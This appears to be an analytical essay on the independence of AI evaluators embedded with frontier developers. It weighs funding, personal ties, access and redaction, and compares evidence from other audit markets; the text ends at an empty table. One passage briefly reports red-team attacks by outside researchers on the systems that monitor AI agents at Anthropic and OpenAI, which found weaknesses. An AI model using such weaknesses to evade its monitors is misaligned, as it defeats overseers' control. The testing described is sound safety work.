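In September 2026 people in AI safety began to argue publicly about whether the evaluators who work with frontier developers are independent of them. Dario Amodei had named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators Anthropic would host. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, soon replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. On 18 September Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture for the same kind of work. The same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out how developers and evaluators should arrange such work. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation firms. In November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman began to argue that the Forum's members, twelve research organisations, are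 too close to the industry.

People in this dispute often mean different things by "independent". An evaluator may take no money from a developer but share an office with its staff, or have no personal ties to the developer but need its permission to publish. Judging funding, personal ties, access and control over publication separately is clearer.

| Line of independence | What to ask about an evaluator | Condition in the Forum's letter |
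|---|---|---|
| Money | Would it lose income if its findings displeased the developer? | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on findings |
| People | Do the people doing the work have jobs, shares or friendships at stake? | Evaluators disclose potential conflicts and reduce them |
| Access | Can it see what it needs, and can the developer cut it off? | Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation |
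| Publication | Who decides what outsiders may read? | Evaluators have full editorial control, and developers may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons |

A hospital group that sees "independently evaluated" in Vendor A's brochure could ask the vendor all four questions. The letter has no legal force, but its signatories want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. They cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example. Under AEF-1, an evaluator discloses its ties to the developer and answers a checklist of questions about them. METR and Transluce have used the standard.

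### Free tokens and the source of donations

METR refuses developers' money but accepts free tokens from them, and SE Gyges thinks the difference is too small to make METR independent. Tokens are developers' main product, and METR could resell its own for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would. Tokens are also valuable enough to steal. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models and used up a substantial amount of credit.

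If METR paid for its tokens, however, it would become a customer of the companies it tests. ECRI borrows medical devices free of charge, which is harmless as long as it only tests them. It would look worse if ECRI also used a borrowed scanner to treat paying patients. METR says it uses free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so some of the tokens support work that METR would otherwise have to pay for.

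METR also used Anthropic's tokens for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the tokens went on data analysis, so an Anthropic product helped to analyse the evidence about Anthropic. METR's website doesn't state the value of its free tokens, and a yearly figure would help readers decide how much they matter.

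Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce already discloses each year how much of its revenue comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, 6% came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees, and 32% from similar donations by Anthropic employees. None of its revenue came from the companies themselves. METR's rules would have required Transluce to refuse all these donations. Transluce may also charge developers for evaluations, but it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026.

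Transluce has a reason not to offend people at Anthropic, because losing 32% of its revenue would hurt. But employees who donate to an evaluator may well want it to be strict with their employer, and they can't cancel a donation after a bad report, although they can decide not to repeat it. Transluce gives separate figures, so readers can see that it has more to lose by annoying Anthropic's staff than OpenAI's, and can allow for that when comparing its findings on the two companies.

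Critics also trace METR's donations back to people with an interest in Anthropic. Much of the argument concerns Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. SE Gyges says Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which in turn gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

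Open Philanthropy names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, as its main funders (*Dustin Moskovitz*). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy with the couple. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the couple's stake in Anthropic at $500 million and says they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, but Longterm Wiki is a reference site, so the figure needs more caution. If they did move the stake, they no longer gain personally from it when Anthropic's value rises, but the nonprofit has more to give away. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expects this reply and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

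A shareholding connected to METR only through a charity and a research institute seems unlikely to change the wording of a METR report. METR also has many donors. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the RAND grant.

But the sums may soon be much larger. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI share sales could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. It describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for this money. METR bans donations from developers' employees but already lists pooled funds among its supporters, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR.

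### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it for the evaluation and does a great deal of other business with it. According to Anthropic, the group the two companies formed in December 2025 is a practice dedicated to Claude, and they also launched a joint service for clients' technology chiefs. Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt Claude, and could lose some if its evaluators published a report that frightened those companies.

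Under the Forum's letter, an embedded evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture fails this condition. Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The condition still applies because it covers whole organisations and Faculty is part of Accenture, though a unit with its own managers may be somewhat freer than the rest of the firm.

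Anthropic defines independence differently. In its October statement, it said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet that standard, since it is one of the world's largest consulting firms and would survive losing Anthropic as a client. METR has no commercial relationship with Anthropic, but it could do much less without the models and free tokens that developers provide. Anthropic's definition could therefore favour Accenture, which has a large commercial interest, over METR, a small nonprofit that has none.

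On financial independence, the Forum's condition is better than Anthropic's definition because it takes account of the people inside a firm. Losing a client might barely affect Accenture as a whole, but it would certainly matter to the executive in charge of the Claude practice, who might try to influence whoever runs the evaluation.

There is still a case for using Accenture. It helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI, so it probably knows more than METR about how an agent goes wrong in an insurance office or a hospital. It can also work on a much larger scale. If Anthropic spreads its promised $1 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year on building up this kind of evaluation, not counting Accenture's own billion. Anthropic has also admitted that pooled or government funding would be better.

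Choosing another large firm might not help. PwC is rolling out Claude to its staff and will train and certify 30,000 of them, according to Anthropic, and KPMG is building Claude into its platform for clients. If the Forum's condition became compulsory, more of the work would probably go to nonprofits and specialised firms. The leaders of several such organisations signed the letter, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence. Yandle's theory would lead us to expect this, but the signatories' interest doesn't make the condition wrong. Their own organisations would also have to give up other significant business with any developer they wanted to evaluate from the inside.

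### A rival's stake in OpenAI's assessor

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors. One was Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and that Anthropic had invested in in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) uses this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* to illustrate a gap in the AEF-1 standard. Clause 2.2 bars "the system provider", meaning the developer under evaluation, from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, but it doesn't cover control by a competitor. Under clause 2.4, Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake wouldn't disqualify Goodfire.

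Bak-Coleman is right about the wording, but Goodfire is not a clear example of the harm. An investor doesn't necessarily control a company, and Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It also isn't obvious which outcome Anthropic would prefer, since it would gain as OpenAI's rival if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, but would also gain as an investor if Goodfire pleased OpenAI and won more work.

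Confidentiality may be the bigger problem, since an embedded assessor can learn things that a competitor could use. AEF-1 could bar competitors from control and still allow small investments that the evaluator discloses. Medicine has an intermediate rule that might also suit evaluators. Bak-Coleman reports that on the panels that write guidelines for American heart specialists, someone with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

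### Job talks, old employers and friends

AEF-1's checklist also includes a question on whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman found both situations in published work. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits the recent job. While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

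That answer was accurate, and METR did not hide the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own report. Clause 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, which clearly covers a possible job with the developer. The gap is therefore in the checklist, which is narrower than the clause it is meant to help people follow. This is still a fault, because busy people tend to answer only the question in front of them. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. The Forum could close most of the gap by adding recent jobs, recent consulting and current job talks to one line of its checklist.

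Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, though. METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, has a sensible test. Staff describe any conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most outsiders probably would if the person was negotiating for a job with the company under assessment, unless that person did only routine work that a colleague checked. Removing the evaluator would have been difficult for METR, because the whole team amounted to only about two and a half full-time people.

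Conflicts of interest that arise from friendships are harder to put on a checklist. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. SE Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That seems a good idea, as long as the firm has no Claude consulting practice of its own.

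In September, Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face episode is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This is a good answer to the charge that the two roles overlapped, but a fuller answer would include the date the investigator first knew the appointment was possible.

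Bak-Coleman's broader criticism of the Forum's members is that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between these organisations. For example, Page Hedley leads the Forum member Guidelight and has also worked for OpenAI, a charitable funder and a university research centre. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. He signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of AIUC, which certifies AI agents.

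A network like this is weak evidence that any particular report is biased, since some people leave a company because they disagree with it. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw the diagram of these connections and asks readers to point out mistakes. Bak-Coleman's main point, though, is about public trust. If oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for "independent" pollution inspectors, few people would trust the inspectors, however honest they were. AI evaluators can expect the same doubt from people who have never met them.

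### Who can end the access

Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is far more access than most outside evaluators get, but Anthropic can withdraw it. SE Gyges argues that the company could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers.

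Working with several developers gives METR some protection, because no single company can end all its work. However, an unusually large share of what METR publishes concerns Anthropic. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed seven reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports or systems, and three of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic is more willing to give outsiders access, which is to its credit, but METR would then lose more if Anthropic withdrew that access.

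Anthropic promised in public to let evaluators in, so it would look terrible if it threw METR out after a harsh report. It could respond less visibly by answering questions more slowly, allowing fewer interviews or agreeing only to a narrower subject next time.

Bak-Coleman correctly says that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure. Better drafting wouldn't change that, because the evaluator completes the checklist for one evaluation and the developer decides whether there will be another. The Forum instead addresses the problem in its letter, which says that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including by suing them, and that evaluators need to be confident their funding will continue after such conclusions. Evaluators cannot provide all this protection themselves, so it will require a binding promise from developers or a law.

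Evaluators also need enough people to use their access. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews. A team equivalent to two and a half people does about half a person-year of work in eleven weeks. That may be enough to study one question, such as how fast the company's research is accelerating, but it is far too little for everything Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do.

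Gyges's harshest charge is that Amodei's comparison with the supervisors inside banks is "a malicious lie" meant to sabotage regulation, and that METR is complicit because it did not correct the record. The comparison is misleading, since bank supervisors work for the government and METR has no power over Anthropic. But Gyges's essay offers no direct evidence of Amodei's motives, and METR had already said that it did not claim to audit developers or provide meaningful oversight of them. Nine days after the essay appeared, Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, also warned that talk of "auditing" was premature. The Forum's signatories regard embedded evaluation as an addition to wider public oversight, not a replacement for it.

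### What outsiders may read

METR published its assessment on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

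METR also published results that complicated the conclusion. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that guess was.

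It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Faster progress might please investors, but it would alarm anyone worried about AI that improves itself, and the Future of Life Institute later used METR's evidence to condemn the company. So the result itself doesn't suggest that METR was trying to please its host.

However, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, by contrast, METR said that none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions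 noted in the text.

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This is a respectable reason, even for safety, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research might help every other company do the same. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. A right to remove anything non-public is also much wider than the Forum's letter would have allowed, since under the letter Anthropic could have redacted only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

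METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other scientists' opinions are most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, and a slight bias is also more likely to change the conclusion unnoticed. The Forum's letter offers a partial remedy, which is for developers to give several evaluators access and allow them to say where they disagree. A second team could then read the unredacted evidence and say whether it agreed with METR's conclusion.

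METR did disagree with Anthropic publicly on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level meant to give notice before the risk becomes serious. METR had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so publishing the disagreement counts in favour of its independence. The disagreement was mild, though, and one a company could easily accept. A better test will come when METR concludes that Anthropic should delay a model.

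### Whether a small field excuses close ties

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. There is a good deal of truth in this. Very few people outside those companies have trained a frontier model, and someone who has knows where problems are likely to be. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with a former colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI would lose many of the best candidates.

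Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Large consulting firms may have fewer personal ties to the developers, but they often have more contracts with them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. These reviewers would be skilled and have little reason to be lenient, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate faults and copy what they saw.

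But a shortage of independent experts only explains why evaluators have close ties to developers. It doesn't make those ties harmless, and it doesn't affect every part of an evaluator's work. Finding hidden behaviour in a model takes rare skill, but someone from outside the field, such as a retired judge or a hospital's head of patient safety, could decide whether an evaluator who is discussing a job elsewhere should be kept off a project. They could also check whether a summary fairly reflects the findings.

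How much the ties matter also depends on whether anyone else can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Engineers at the two companies can check those weaknesses, so the testers' personal ties hardly matter.

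Readers of the November assessment cannot check it, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. They have to rely on METR's judgement, so the job talks, the social ties and the free tokens matter much more than they would in a report that other scientists could check.

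## What experiments and other audit markets show about paid judgement

No experiment appears to have tested whether a developer's money, or the hope of a job with a developer, changes what an AI evaluator reports. Researchers have measured the effect of payment in other trades, sometimes by checking an auditor's figures against the true ones. The best of these studies took place in factories in western India.

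### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

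Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe testing a different arrangement with the pollution board. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants of the relevant kind in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement for two years.

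| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |

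In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor's accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / standard deviation of the engineers' readings,

and then averaged the results. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned the highest fee.

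Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mostly dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, while about 5% did under the new arrangement.

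Some audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen it, so the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest firms. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful when their pay stopped depending on the client, so a large part of the problem was evidently within their control.

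About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, although the fall was clear only for water pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The pollution board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases, but it seldom did so when a plant was only slightly over. Because the audits changed what plants did through the board's power to punish them, an equally accurate report on an AI model might change much less if nobody who reads it can penalise the developer.

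The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also made the estimated fall in pollution larger. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors would eventually collude with the engineers who check them.

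Gujarat adopted the idea across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says it mattered that industry, auditors and officials already agreed that the old system was failing. Neither organisation reports how well the statewide scheme has worked, so the evidence for it still comes from the original experiment.

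### When advisers admit a conflict

Most rules about conflicts of interest require much less than Gujarat did. They let advisers keep a conflict as long as they disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises a series of experiments in which disclosure did badly.

In one experiment, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser with better information about the jar suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and some of those had to disclose this. Those who disclosed their interest exaggerated more than those who didn't. Guessers who were told about the interest didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they earned less than guessers who weren't told. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) got a similar result in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, where participants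 guessed the selling prices of real houses in Pittsburgh.

There are two likely reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say. They may also feel less responsible once the client has been warned. In a follow-up experiment, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

Another experiment found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. Participants chose between two dice games, one of which had prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of participants followed the advice if the adviser had revealed this interest, compared with 52% if the adviser had not. Participants who knew of the interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing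 would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. They found it easier to refuse if they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone else.

The hospital group's purchasing manager could easily feel the same pressure. If a consultant says in person, "We also sell monitoring", the manager may feel rude saying no. The manager would do better to learn about the subscriptions from a form before the meeting and decide after the consultant has left.

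Later research has supported only some of these findings. Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers' advice more biased, but it had little or no effect on how clients used the advice. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found this when clients learned how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found it when clients could punish bad advice.

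Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these successes depended on advisers who were obviously lying. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. The earlier experiments used a wide range or gave none, so an adviser could exaggerate and still seem honest. Cain helped run those earlier experiments, so he has a reason to defend them, but anyone can check how wide the ranges were. The experiments suggest that disclosure helps most when clients can find out afterwards whether the advice was good.

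AI evaluators often work with wide ranges, as METR did when it estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A biased evaluator could choose a convenient figure from such a range without lying, and might not even notice. Cain and Banker think that most professionals with a conflict of interest sincerely ask what is best for the client but, when the answer is unclear, tend to settle on the option that also pays them. Many doctors with ties to opioid makers, for example, probably believed that their patients needed the drugs.

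Disclosure can also be unfair to good advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. As the researchers had predicted, disclosure damaged the relationship more than lawmakers would have intended. A consultancy that is right about Vendor A could lose the contract by disclosing its subscriptions.

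The hospital group would still be worse off if the conflict were kept secret, because it has months to decide and can ask someone else. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. This happened only if they received both opinions together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That is more plausible for coin jars, whose contents somebody can count, than for AI systems whose worst failures may never come to light.

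### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they rated mortgage-backed securities, which are investments repaid from large numbers of home loans. The firms that issued the securities hired the agencies and could drop them, much as AI developers can with evaluators. Many securities with excellent ratings then lost much of their value.

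This sequence of events doesn't prove that the fees caused the bad ratings. The agencies may have made an honest mistake about house prices, as did many investors risking their own money. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts that banks sell to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later lower. Some people at the agency therefore understood the risks better than its ratings showed.

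Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which an honest mistake about the economy wouldn't easily explain. Payment therefore probably inflated some ratings. But nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, and companies that buy many ratings may differ from others in ways that also affect how agencies judge them. The study also can't show how much of the financial crisis was due to inflated ratings.

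In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would receive payment up front. An agency could then keep its fee after giving a harsh rating, but it could still lose the next contract. Accenture would face the same risk even if Anthropic paid it up front.

### Accountants who sold consulting

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after revealing that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the errors. Similar scandals followed at WorldCom, Xerox and other large companies. Cain says in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that the auditors had conflicts of interest in each case, and that perhaps the most important source of these conflicts was selling consulting to audit clients. An unfavourable audit could lose an accounting firm its consulting work as well as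 its audit fee.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require this. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

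The evidence that consulting caused the failures is weaker than the evidence about credit ratings. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, so the auditors of many honest companies had the same conflict of interest, and a list of scandals can't show that consulting made fraud more likely to go unnoticed. To show that, researchers would need to compare companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors with otherwise similar companies that bought little. A fall in scandals after 2002 wouldn't be enough either, because the Act changed several things at once. Loewenstein and colleagues say only that people have attributed the collapses "at least in part" to consulting. The restriction may still have been sensible, because a company can usually buy its consulting from another firm.

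Stock analysts show the risk of trusting experts with conflicts of interest, even when most of them agree. Many worked for banks that wanted business from the companies these analysts covered. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure only whether a tool's results differ by race and gender, so a tool could pass while rejecting nearly everyone over 50.

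According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers who looked at 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but a jobseeker cannot tell which.

Most of the published audits showed that the tool met a rule of thumb for bias used by the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, although other research suggested that many such tools do not. The researchers concluded that employers were probably publishing good results and withholding bad ones. A company's lawyers might advise this, because publishing an audit that showed discrimination could lead to lawsuits, while breaking the city's law by withholding it might be less risky.

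An honest auditor can't solve this problem alone. Suppose ten employers order audits, five tools fail, and only the five passing audits are published. Every auditor has told the truth, but the public sees a perfect record. A vendor that shows the hospital group one excellent evaluation may have withheld two poor ones, so the group should ask for a list of every evaluation the vendor has commissioned.

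The city also did little to enforce its law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller criticised how the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints and found its reviews of companies inaccurate. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

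In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports straight to a regulator that regularly punished the worst polluters. New York left employers to publish their audits and seldom checked whether they had. Even in Gujarat, though, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a typical year.

### Who audits in nine other industries

Governments don't always leave auditing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear power stations, government contractors and electricity networks. For each system, the paper examines who writes the tests, collects the evidence and judges it.

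Public bodies tend to do more of the audit work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking a company's claims is expensive, the evidence is sensitive, or a few companies dominate the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, government staff collect the evidence with the operator's employees and judge it themselves. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors.

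Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for advanced AI. Governments would take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could check companies' procedures and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

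The comparison shows what governments have chosen to do, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well the nine systems work. They assume that a system works better when its auditors suit the risks. Some of their measures are also crude. They judged public concern about an industry by counting Google News results, and the rarity of auditors' skills by salaries. They also warn that many auditors appointed by public bodies have conflicts of interest too, because they do consulting work at the same time. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that private auditing is the natural arrangement for dangerous technology, but much weaker support for any particular number of inspectors.

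In the hospital group's case, this division would have the government examine the most dangerous abilities of the model behind Vendor A's assistant. The assistant itself is more like a radio device, one of many products from many companies, and a private tester could examine it under public rules.

### Advisers who exaggerate danger

Most of the evidence from audit markets is about assessors who were too lenient with the companies that paid them, such as the auditors in Gujarat and the rating agencies. Critics of AI safety specialists often make the opposite complaint, that specialists exaggerate danger to create work for themselves.

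Experts sometimes recommend unnecessary work, as the Swiss dentists and Austrian computer repairers described earlier did. Payment can push experts towards finding problems or overlooking them, depending on which earns them more.

The coin-jar experiments also paid advisers to exaggerate, although about money rather than danger. Advisers felt freer to exaggerate a jar's value once they had disclosed their incentive. A safety consultant who says "I should warn you that we sell monitoring" might likewise feel freer to exaggerate a risk. That is a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not test it.

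There is much less evidence about people who warn of rare disasters. To catch a dentist inventing a cavity, researchers need a patient whose teeth are known to be healthy. They could test a safety consultancy in a similar way, with a triage assistant whose error rate had already been measured on thousands of past patients. But nobody has an advanced AI model that is known to be safe from loss of control, so nobody can measure how often specialists raise false alarms about one. The studies of dentists and repairers justify some suspicion of a consultancy that sells repairs, but they show little about whether a researcher is exaggerating the risk of a catastrophe.

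### What a second tester could check in AI

Gujarat's re-checks worked because two teams could measure the same emissions with the same instruments and expect similar numbers. Some findings about AI are just as easy to repeat, but for others a second team wouldn't know what to measure.

| Evaluator's finding | What a second tester could do | How well this would work |
|---|---|---|
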